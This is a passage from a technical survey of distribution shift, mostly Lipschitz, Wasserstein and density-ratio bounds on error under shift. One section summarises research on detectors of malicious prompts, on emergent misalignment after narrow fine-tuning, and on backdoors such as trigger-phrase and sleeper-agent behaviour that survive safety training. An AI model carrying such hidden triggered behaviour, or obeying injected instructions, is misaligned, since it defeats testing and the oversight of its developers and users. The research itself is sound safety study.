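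In other cases, better ordinary accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with different seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, further training slightly raised accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and lowered it at the new one. They found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets. Earlier studies could easily miss the pattern. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the inverse relationship disappeared, and the versions had similar ordinary accuracy but different shifted accuracy. Keeping the version with the best ordinary accuracy, as is usual, would discard the models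 that do best after the shift.

Wrong labels can produce a reversal too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a spurious clue to the label, and corrupted each label with probability one half. Among networks that fitted these noisy labels perfectly, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on images without the spurious clue. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training on noisy labels stopped short of a perfect fit. They argue that a network can fit wrong labels only by using features irrelevant to the task. Each such feature does little harm on $P$, but a shift can move many of them at once. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, more training data increased ordinary accuracy and reduced accuracy on shifted data. The noise level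 and the spurious clue were both artificial, so these experiments show that a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

Average accuracy on a shifted test set can also hide a large subset on which better models do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested on about 71,000 from another. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the shifted test set, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Accuracy on the remaining X-rays must therefore rise steeply enough with ordinary accuracy to outweigh the fall on this subset. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including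 some that affect the lining of the lungs.

Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for images that would make the correlation negative, so it isn't a typical sample. But the result is not just an accident of the search, because they measured the final correlation on models that weren't used in the selection, and random subsets of images kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the reversed subset varied a great deal, and in a test on sketches of objects it was only 6% of the images. In the preprint, they claim that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging, but in the abstract of the published version they write "can be", which fits the evidence better.

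Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line appears because popular test sets lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If so, the high correlations describe the shifts that researchers happened to collect, and users can't count on them under other kinds of shift.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

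For recent models, it is harder to say which test data count as shifted. Researchers designed the older image tests to differ in style from the training photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that datasets gathered from across the web already include many of these styles. A high score on such a test may therefore mean that the model trained on similar images, rather than that it can handle new ones.

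Controlled rewording partly avoids this problem, because the tester makes the change and can compare accuracy before and after. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports ten such comparisons on five tasks. Accuracy fell in all ten, but by very different amounts:

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
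| Longer text | 97% | 96% |
| New symbols for multiple-choice options | 65% | 60% |
| Added distractor | 65% | 55% |
| Different worked examples in the prompt | 90% | 78% |
| Typing errors | 96% | 80% |
| Rephrased template | 98% | 71% |

Half of the ten changes lowered accuracy by five percentage points or less. The largest drop, 27 points, was on a task with 98% accuracy in the original wording, so high initial accuracy did not prevent a large drop. Accuracy on another task, which started at 97%, fell only five points when its template was rephrased.

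A bigger gap can appear when the new inputs come from a different source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. One of them uses the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, it had a 99.7% chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When the researchers left whole datasets out of training and tested on those, the chance fell to 91.2%, so the rate of wrongly ordered pairs rose nearly thirtyfold. This average understates the drop on the datasets that matter most, because it includes harmless prompts that are easy to classify in either test.

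A comparison between models can change even when the inputs are of a familiar kind. Suppose two models both answer 99% of easy questions correctly, but one answers 60% of hard questions correctly and the other 30%. On a benchmark with 95% easy questions, they score 97.1% and 95.6%, which is nearly a tie. If half of a user's questions are hard, they score 79.5% and 64.5%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) analyses 25 popular benchmarks in seven fields and finds that a benchmark's mix of difficulty often differs from the intended one.

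Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the harmful answers appeared only with that phrase, so tests without it would have missed them. The group later described "inductive backdoors", in which the model generalises to a trigger that never occurs in the fine-tuning data.

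In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They also tried to get a better-behaved model from the same narrow data by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that was better aligned on the broad questions at an equal or lower training loss. Retraining BERT with a new seed sometimes produced a model that handled swapped subjects, but here retraining didn't help, at least for the one fine-tuning task they tried. The model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, and fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and test questions in overlapping directions.

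More training doesn't necessarily remove such behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that behaviour tied to a trigger survived later safety training that did not contain the trigger.

Many of the natural shifts in these studies reduce accuracy by a moderate and fairly predictable amount, much less than a worst-case perturbation could. But the tumour detectors that scored 50% and those that scored 95% at a new hospital were equally accurate at the old ones, and only labelled slides from the new hospital could reveal the difference.

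## How much does a limit on the model's rate of change guarantee?

The spiked model failed because its output could climb from 0 to 1 within half a millionth of the input range. A limit on the model's Lipschitz constant rules out such spikes and implies a bound on the error at perturbed inputs.

### The additive bound

Let the model $h$ have Lipschitz constant $L_h$ and the true function $f$ have constant $L_f$. A perturbation moves an input $x$ to a point $x'$ at most a distance $r$ away. We can split the error at $x'$ by going back through the original input:

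$$h(x') - f(x') \;=\; [h(x') - h(x)] + [h(x) - f(x)] + [f(x) - f(x')].$$

The model's output changes by at most $L_h r$ between $x$ and $x'$, and the true answer changes by at most $L_f r$. What remains is the error at the original input, so

$$|h(x') - f(x')| \;\le\; |h(x) - f(x)| + (L_h + L_f)\,r.$$

This holds for every $x'$ within reach, including the one an attacker would pick. Averaging over $P$ therefore bounds the adversarial risk:

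$$\text{adversarial risk} \;\le\; \text{average error} + (L_h + L_f)\,r.$$

If the correct answer is the original label, we compare $h(x')$ with $f(x)$. We then never evaluate the true function at $x'$, so the added term is only $L_h r$.

Suppose the average error is 0.02 and inputs can move by 0.05. If the constants are 2 for the model and 1 for the true function, the bound is $0.02 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.17$, or 0.12 if the error is measured against the original label. If the model's constant is 100, the bound is 5.07, which is useless for outputs between 0 and 1 because no error can exceed 1. The spiked model has a constant of two million, so its bound is about 20,000 even if inputs can move by only 0.01.

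The root mean squared error obeys the same inequality, so a mean squared error of 0.0004, whose root is 0.02, also gives 0.17. For other losses, *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that when the label stays fixed, the loss changes at a rate of at most the model's constant times the loss function's own constant. This product replaces $L_h$. For absolute error, the loss function's constant is 1.

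The bound can be loose even when the constants are small. For $h(x) = x^2$ and $f(x) = x$ on $[0, 1]$, with inputs that move by up to 0.1, the bound gives $0.167 + 0.3 = 0.467$, while the true adversarial risk is 0.207. Both functions rise, so their changes partly cancel in the difference $h - f$, which has a constant of only 1. Using that constant gives 0.267, but a developer who doesn't know $f$ usually has to add the two separate constants.

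### Margins for classifiers

A classifier's answer jumps at a boundary, so we apply the Lipschitz condition to its scores. Suppose it computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. If every score has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving the input by $r$ lowers the top score by at most $Lr$ and raises any other by at most $Lr$, so the prediction can't change while the margin exceeds $2Lr$. If the classifier instead compares a single score with a cut-off, the prediction can't change while the score is more than $Lr$ from the cut-off. With several scores, if $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector in Euclidean distance, a margin above $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$ is enough.

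With $L = 2$ and $r = 0.05$, the required margin is 0.2. If the classifier gets 95% of 10,000 fresh test examples right by more than that margin, the test-set bound gives 95% confidence that at least 93.8% of inputs from $P$ keep their correct label under every perturbation of size up to $r$. With $L = 100$, the required margin is 10, but scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies $L$ by ten.

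### From moved inputs to moved distributions

A natural shift may leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way, so no small $r$ covers it. The Wasserstein distance $W_1(P, Q)$ measures the average movement instead. A transport plan $\pi$ pairs each input $x$ from $P$ with an input $x'$ from $Q$, and the distance is the average length of the moves under the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(P, Q) \;=\; \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \pi}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

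Shifting the uniform distribution on $[0, 1]$ right by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1. Moving 1% of the inputs right by 10 and leaving the rest in place gives the same distance.

To extend the additive bound, write $e(x) = |h(x) - f(x)|$ for the error at $x$. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $L_h + L_f$, so for any transport plan

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] - \mathbb{E}_P[e] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[e(x') - e(x)] \;\le\; (L_h + L_f)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x - x'\|.$$

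The left-hand side is the same for every plan, so we may use the cheapest one:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[e] + (L_h + L_f)\,W_1(P, Q).$$

Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) use this argument in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, but they measure each move by its squared length, so their bound contains the square root of the total.

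Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality shows that no smaller multiple of the distance would do for every error function. It states that

$$W_1(P, Q) \;=\; \sup_{g}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[g] - \mathbb{E}_P[g]\big),$$

where $g$ ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For any two distributions, then, some function with constant $L$ has an average that rises by the full $L\,W_1(P, Q)$.

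This bound applies even when the supports of $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap. In the example of the odd and even points, $P$ and $Q$ have no input in common, so density ratios give no finite bound, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. If the two Lipschitz constants add up to 10, the average error rises by at most 0.01. But both constants must then hold on inputs that $P$ never produces. A developer can inspect the model on those inputs, but no amount of data from $P$ can confirm that the true function satisfies its Lipschitz constant there.

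Duality can also be used to estimate the distance from samples. In *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose treatments and score each one with a predictive model of patient outcomes. This search tends to find treatments whose predicted benefits are wrong, so the method caps the Wasserstein distance between the proposed treatments and those in past data. Computing that distance exactly can take time that grows with the cube of the sample size, so a "critic" network is trained to serve as $g$. A critic that misses the best $g$ underestimates the distance. The cap applies only to the treatments, so it doesn't limit how much patients at a new hospital differ from those in the past data.

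### Training against the worst distribution

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss on the sample. Write $\hat{P}_n$ for the distribution that gives each of the $n$ training examples equal weight. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the model with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions within a chosen distance $\rho$ of $\hat{P}_n$:

$$\min_h\; \max_{Q:\, W_1(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell_h(z)],$$

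where $\ell_h(z)$ is the loss of model $h$ on example $z$. The maximum runs over infinitely many distributions. Under mild conditions, however, it equals a simpler expression, which Villuendas and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat{P}_n}\Big[\max_{z'}\big(\ell_h(z') - \lambda\|z - z'\|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

We can read $\lambda$ as a penalty on the attacker for each unit of distance an example moves. If $\lambda$ is at least the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the attacker gains nothing by moving any example and the inner maximum is the ordinary loss. Setting $\lambda = L$ shows that the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus $L\rho$, a result that *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls Lipschitz regularisation. Penalising a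 large Lipschitz constant during training therefore also limits the loss under the worst shift.

Attacks on single inputs correspond to a different distance, $W_\infty$, which measures the longest move in the transport plan rather than the average move. The earlier equality between worst-case attacks and distribution shifts means that the average of the largest loss within $r$ of each input equals the largest average loss over all $Q$ with $W_\infty(P, Q) \le r$. Moving every input to its worst point gives one such $Q$, and no other such $Q$ has a higher average loss, because each has a transport plan in which no input moves farther than $r$.

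Adversarial training fits a network to the worst perturbation of each training example, or the worst one it can find. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that this is DRO with $W_\infty$ in place of $W_1$. Protection against a $W_1$ shift of the same size is a stronger requirement, as explained in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, because $W_1$ limits only the average distance that inputs move, so an attacker can move some farther than others. For $x^2$ and $x$ with an average limit of 0.1, an attacker can move inputs at the ends of the interval by up to 0.32 and leave those near the middle alone, which raises the risk from 0.207 to about 0.225.

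### What the 2026 analyses prove

These results concern the worst distribution within some distance. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead ask how well a model trained on a sample from $P$ does on one particular $Q$. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region, that the loss lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, and that it has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ for every candidate model. Under these conditions, ordinary training satisfies, with high probability,

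$$\text{excess loss on } Q \;\le\; L\,W_1(P, Q) + (J_P - J_Q) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The excess loss is the model's average loss on $Q$ minus $J_Q$, the smallest average loss that any candidate could achieve there. $J_P$ is the corresponding minimum on $P$, and $C$ depends on the richness of the class, the maximum loss and the desired confidence.

For DRO, the bound replaces $W_1(P, Q)$ with the distance from $Q$ to the nearest distribution within $\rho$ of $P$. This distance is zero if $\rho$ is at least $W_1(P, Q)$, but the bound also adds a penalty equal to the most that a shift of size $\rho$ can raise the loss of the best model for $P$.

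They also study "robust satisficing", in which the developer accepts a training loss up to $\varepsilon$ above the minimum and then picks the model whose loss can grow most slowly per unit of Wasserstein distance. That growth rate, which is never larger than $L$, replaces $L$ in the bound, but the bound also includes an added $\varepsilon$.

A small example from the paper shows what these trades are worth. A decision $x$ between 0 and 1 incurs the loss $|1 - xz|$, where $z$ is always 1 in training and always $a$ afterwards. Ordinary training chooses $x = 1$, and so does DRO with $\rho = 0.5$. Satisficing with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ chooses $x = 0.4$. The formulas of Li and colleagues give the following losses, with the bounds in brackets:

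| New value $a$ | Ordinary training | DRO | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 (0) | 0 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 2 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0.2 (1) |
| 3 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 0.2 (1.4) |

Li and colleagues prove that the bound for ordinary training is exact in this example for every $Q$ in the bounded region, so the coefficient $L$ can't be improved in general. In this example, DRO's penalty cancels the whole reduction in the effect of the shift that they attribute to it, so its bound is never below the one for ordinary training. Satisficing does much better after a large upward shift and clearly worse when there is none.

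Their simulation results are also mixed. In one simulation, a retailer orders two products and loses 1 for each unsold unit and 3 or 5, depending on the product, for each unit of unmet demand. The methods were given the size of the shift in average demand but not its direction. Over 500 random directions, satisficing did worse overall than both DRO and ordinary training. When the methods were given the correct direction but a size that was much too small, satisficing could beat DRO, provided demand rose mainly for the product with the costlier shortages.

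These simulations allowed only shifts in the mean of a normal distribution. Under unrestricted shifts, DRO gives the same order quantity as ordinary training in this problem. The loss has the same steepest slope whatever the retailer orders, so the worst case adds the same $L\rho$ to the loss for every order quantity.

Villuendas and colleagues compared distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with ordinary training on traffic routing and on choosing cheap networks. Ordinary training remained competitive when the constraints left few options. DRO was more useful when the new data differed from the training data and there were enough options for overfitting to occur. Because these are operations problems, the results are weak evidence about large neural networks.

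For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) limits how much robust training can raise the loss on the unshifted data distribution $P$. If the set of distributions considered in training includes $P$, the robust model's loss on $P$ is at most $2L\rho$ above the best achievable. With $L = 3$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the difference is at most 0.3.

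Making sure that the set includes $P$ is hard in high dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, the distance between a sample of $n$ examples and the distribution it came from shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the distance in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many examples. *Concave Certificates* (2026) uses this rate to set the size of its worst-case bound. Li and colleagues keep the faster $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate because they compare average losses under the sample and under $P$, without requiring the two distributions to be close.

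### Where the bound is weak

More data from $P$ reduces the uncertainty about the average error but leaves the Lipschitz term unchanged. With a measured error of 0.02, constants of 2 and 1, and $r = 0.05$ as before, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.182 after 10,000 tests and 0.171 after a million. Even a model with no error on $P$ has a bound of 0.15.

The constant is also a worst case over the whole input space, so one steep region raises the bound for every input. Suppose $P$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the correct label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The outputs of a model with constant $L$ at $0.5 - t$ and $0.5 + t$ differ by at most $2Lt$, while the labels differ by 1, so the two errors add up to at least $1 - 2Lt$. Integrating over $t$ gives an average error of at least $1/(4L)$, which a ramp of slope $L$ achieves.

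An average error of 0.02 therefore needs a constant of 12.5. With $r = 0.05$, the bound against the original label is $0.02 + 0.625 = 0.645$. The true adversarial risk is only 0.1, because the ramp covers 8% of the interval and the model is flat everywhere else.

A developer could instead choose $L$ to minimize the bound $1/(4L) + Lr$. The best value is about 2.2, which lowers the bound to 0.224. But the resulting model has an average error of 0.112 and a true adversarial risk of 0.167, so it has a better guarantee than the steeper model but is less accurate and less robust.

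Krishnan and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. For a given loss and data distribution, any desired level of average performance requires the model's Lipschitz constant to be at least some minimum. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) has the same conflict in its bound for models trained on generated data and used on real data. The bound includes the square root of $L\,W_1$ and an approximation error. Lowering $L$ reduces the first term but raises the second, so their total may fall and then rise. Because of the square root, even a small shift can add noticeably to the bound. For example, if $L\,W_1$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1.

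One remedy is to measure steepness only near the training data. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) do this in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the largest change in loss within a given distance of each training example, averaged over the examples. The resulting guarantees cover $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ shifts and don't depend on the model's size.

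However, their guarantee contains a sampling term that grows very rapidly with the input dimension. Even for ten-dimensional inputs in a region of diameter 1 and perturbations as large as 0.5, bringing that term below a tenth of the maximum loss requires about 35 trillion training examples. The guarantee also becomes vacuous for large shifts, such as their example of a change from photographs to cartoons.

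The bound fails if the true labelling changes. Suppose a hospital changes its criteria for a diagnosis while its patients stay the same. The inputs haven't moved, so $W_1(P, Q) = 0$, but the old model is now wrong about every patient whose diagnosis changed. If the true function changes from $f$ to $g$, we have to add the average of $|f - g|$ over $Q$ to the bound. If every label flips between 0 and 1 while the inputs stay the same, a perfect model's error goes from 0 to 1.

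We could count the label as part of each example, so that changing a label from 0 to 1 moves the example by 1. Li and colleagues' bound allows this, but the Wasserstein distance then becomes large, and a developer who has only unlabelled inputs from $Q$ can't measure that distance.

The additive bound needs no density regularity. It holds even if $P$ has gaps or thin regions, or puts all its probability on a single point. But without any condition on how $P$ spreads its probability, the added term can't be removed. Suppose every training input is exactly 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 3 - 2x$. The constants are again 1 and 2, and the model is exactly right at 1, so its average error is zero however many examples we collect. At 1.05 the true answer is 1.05 and the model outputs 0.9, an error of 0.15, which is the full $(L_h + L_f)\,r$. If the training inputs were spread around 1, this model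 would make errors on them.

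## What must the distribution of the training data be like?

The model in the last example had no measurable error because every training input was the same point. If $P$ instead gives enough probability to every region where new inputs can fall, a model that fails in such a region also makes errors on $P$. This leads to a bound that doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

### Density ratios

Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$, and let $e(x) \ge 0$ be the model's error at $x$. Suppose that no input is more than $b$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, so that $q(x) \le b\,p(x)$ everywhere. Then

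$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] \;=\; \int e(x)\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; b\int e(x)\,p(x)\,dx \;=\; b\,\mathbb{E}_P[e].$$

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. For example, if $P$ and $Q$ both have densities between 0.5 and 2 on the unit cube, the ratio of $Q$'s density to $P$'s is at most $2/0.5 = 4$, so a model with 3% error on $P$ has at most 12% error on $Q$. The error on $Q$ is exactly 12% if the model errs only where the ratio equals 4.

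The bound holds for any model and any true function, however irregular, as long as inputs are labelled by the same rule under $P$ and $Q$. It explains why random noise did not expose the fifty spikes. Adding independent noise to uniform inputs never raises their density above 1, so noisy inputs land on the spikes no more often than the original inputs do. If the error on $P$ is zero, the bound on $Q$ is also zero, whereas the Lipschitz bound always has a term left over.

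However, $b$ can be very large in high dimensions. If an input has 100 independent features, each with a density ratio of up to 1.1, the ratio for the whole input can reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

### A shifted Gaussian

Many common distributions have no finite $b$. Let $P$ be a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $Q$ be the same distribution shifted by a vector of length $s$, and let $t$ be an input's coordinate in the direction of the shift. The density ratio is $\exp(st - s^2/2)$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. For $s = 1$, it is about 12 at $t = 3$ and 90 at $t = 5$.

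Inputs with such a large $t$ are rare, so we can do better by averaging the ratio than by taking its maximum. For a classifier, $e(x)$ is 1 where the answer is wrong and 0 elsewhere, so $e^2 = e$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[e] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e\,\frac{q}{p}\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^2\right]} \;=\; \exp(s^2/2)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[e]},$$

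because the average of $\exp(2st - s^2)$ under $P$ is $\exp(s^2)$. With an error of 1% on $P$, the bound is 16% for $s = 1$, 74% for $s = 2$ and far above 100% for $s = 3$. It is loose even for $s = 0$, where it gives 10% although nothing has moved.

For this shift, we can also find the exact worst case. A model with error $\varepsilon$ on $P$ does the most damage on $Q$ if its errors fall where the density ratio is largest, which is where $t$ exceeds some cut-off. The cut-off $-\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ gives that region probability $\varepsilon$ under $P$. Under $Q$, the coordinate $t$ has mean $s$ instead of 0, so

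$$\text{worst error on } Q \;=\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon) + s\big).$$

An error of 1% can therefore grow to about 9%, 37% and 75% for $s = 1$, 2 and 3.

To guarantee at most 1% error after the move, the error on $P$ must be at most 0.044% for $s = 1$, 0.00076% for $s = 2$ and 0.000005% for $s = 3$. Confirming these levels with 95% confidence takes about 7,000, 400,000 and 60 million error-free tests, respectively.

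In high dimensions, $s$ can be large even if no single coordinate moves much. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Moving every coordinate of a Gaussian of that dimension by 0.05 standard deviations gives $s \approx 2.8$, which can raise an error of 1% to 67%.

### Total variation and discrepancy

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one region. The set of inputs on which a classifier fails is such a region, so

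$$\text{error on } Q \;\le\; \text{error on } P + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

This bound can work when the density ratio is infinite. If 1% of inputs move to a place that $P$ never reaches, the total variation is only 0.01. For the shifted Gaussian, it equals $\mathrm{erf}\big(s/(2\sqrt{2})\big)$, where erf is the error function, a formula that Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use to certify models that add random noise to their inputs. With an error of 1% on $P$, the three calculations compare as follows:

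| Length of shift | Exact worst case | Cauchy–Schwarz bound | Total variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 16% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 74% | 69% |
| 3 | 75% | 900% | 88% |

Total variation does not measure how far inputs move. Between the odd and even points it reaches its maximum of 1, although each point moves by only 0.001. Kumar and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason. According to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), total variation is also hard to estimate from finite samples.

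Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, reduce the number of regions to compare. They consider only regions on which two models from the learner's class disagree. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to such a region. Let $h^*$ be the model in the class with the smallest sum of errors on $P$ and $Q$, and call that sum $\lambda$. If there are only two labels, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so

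$$\begin{aligned}
\text{err}_Q(h) &\le \text{err}_Q(h^*) + Q(h \ne h^*) \\
&\le \text{err}_Q(h^*) + P(h \ne h^*) + d \\
&\le \text{err}_P(h) + d + \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

A small $d$ is the "closeness" condition from the impossibility theorems, and a small $\lambda$ is "joint accuracy". For thresholds on the odd and even points, $d$ is at most 0.005. The bound is excellent if every point has label 0, because then $\lambda = 0$, but it is useless if the even points have label 1, because then $\lambda$ is almost 1.

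Domain adversarial training, a popular method, learns features that give a low training error and make $P$ and $Q$ look alike, as *UDALM* (2021) explains. This targets the first two terms of the bound but doesn't ensure that $\lambda$ is small. Estimating $d$ takes fewer examples than estimating total variation but requires a search over all pairs of models in the class, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes as hard in practice.

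### Data on a lower-dimensional set

Suppose that the training inputs are uniformly distributed on the line segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ in the plane. Adding 0.001 to the second coordinate of every input moves them all off the segment, so $Q$ gives probability 1 to a region that has probability 0 under $P$. The density ratio is infinite, and the total variation is 1.

If the true function is $x_1$, the model $x_1 + 1{,}000\,x_2$ has zero error on $P$ and an error of 1 after the shift. The same thing happens whenever the training data lie on a curve or surface and a perturbation, however small, moves inputs off it.

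### Comparing small balls

If the true function changes slowly, training inputs near $x$ tell a learner something about the answer at $x$, and the distributions need not overlap so closely. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, therefore compare the probabilities of small balls. Write $B(x, r)$ for the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, and $\Delta$ for the diameter of the input space. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

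$$P(B(x, r)) \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma} Q(B(x, r))$$

for essentially every $x$ in the support of $Q$ and every $r$ up to $\Delta$. A small exponent means that the neighbourhood of each new input contains a fair share of training data.

A bounded density ratio gives $\gamma = 0$. If $P$ is uniform on a square and $Q$ is uniform on a line across it, the density ratio is infinite. But a ball of radius $r$ around a point on the line has probability proportional to $r^2$ under $P$ and to $r$ under $Q$, so $\gamma = 1$. The discrepancy for linear classifiers is at least 1/2 here, so bounds based on discrepancy are nearly uninformative. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that a learner can still succeed on $Q$ with labels from $P$ alone.

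If instead the training data lie on the line and new inputs come from the square, the exponent is infinite because small balls away from the line contain no training data. So the weaker condition doesn't help with perturbations that move inputs outside the support of the training data. The exponent is also infinite for two Gaussians that are far enough apart, and Kpotufe and Martinet suggest that learning may then be hard for any method. Their lower bounds hold even if the learner has unlimited unlabelled inputs from both distributions.

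The transfer exponent depends on the worst point in the support of $Q$. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, take an average over $Q$ instead:

$$\rho_h(P, Q) \;=\; \int \frac{1}{P(B(x, h))}\,dQ(x).$$

They study a simple estimator that predicts at $x$ by averaging the labels of all training examples within distance $h$. With $n$ examples, it has about $n\,P(B(x, h))$ labels to average, so $\rho_h/n$ measures how short of neighbours a typical new input is. If the true function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and largest absolute value $M$, and the label noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, then

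$$\text{mean squared error on } Q \;\le\; c\left\{L^2h^2 + \frac{M^2 + \sigma^2}{n}\,\rho_h(P, Q)\right\}$$

for some numerical constant $c$. A larger $h$ gives the estimator more neighbours, but their labels are less relevant to $x$.

These measures differ when $P$ has density $2x$ on $[0, 1]$ and $Q$ is uniform. The density ratio, $1/(2x)$, is infinite at 0, and $\gamma = 1$. The interval from 0 to 0.01 has probability 0.0001 under $P$ and 0.01 under $Q$, a hundredfold difference. But few inputs from $Q$ fall near 0, so the average shortage of neighbours is less severe. For $h = 0.01$, $\rho_h$ is about 165, only 3.3 times the value of 50 it would have if $P$ were also uniform.

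This affects how much data a learner needs. Given only that $\gamma = 1$, the theory of Pathak and colleagues gives a mean squared error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples. Using $\rho_h$ directly gives a rate of nearly $n^{-2/3}$, so the same reduction takes a little over 32 times as many. They also prove that no other estimator achieves a better rate over families of distributions with a given limit on how fast $\rho_h$ grows as $h$ shrinks.

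Pathak and colleagues show that when the density ratio is at most $b$, $n$ training examples from $P$ are about as useful as $n/b$ from $Q$. If $b = 4$, training on 10,000 examples from $P$ should give roughly the same accuracy as training on 2,500 from $Q$. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) finds that another standard method, kernel ridge regression, is also close to optimal under a bounded ratio when carefully tuned.

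These guarantees apply only to particular learning methods, so they don't cover a model from an unknown source, unlike the density-ratio bound, which holds for any trained model.

### A certificate for language models

A density bound can describe the perturbation rather than the training data. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study random changes to prompts, such as typing errors and altered formatting. They treat each change as a random vector added to the model's internal representation of the prompt. Their certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that the change makes the answer wrong.

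The certificate is easiest to prove for noise that is uniform on a box, but real perturbations are not uniform. Zhou and colleagues assume that the density of the real perturbation is at most $C$ inside a box of volume $V$, and that the perturbation falls outside the box with probability at most $\eta$. For any failure event $A$,

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(A) \;\le\; C\,V\,\Pr_{\text{uniform}}(A) + \eta.$$

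This is the density-ratio bound with $b = CV$, plus $\eta$ for the part of the distribution that the ratio doesn't cover. For example, if $CV = 4$, $\eta = 0.02$, and the failure probability under uniform noise is at most 2%, then the failure probability under the real perturbation is at most 10%.

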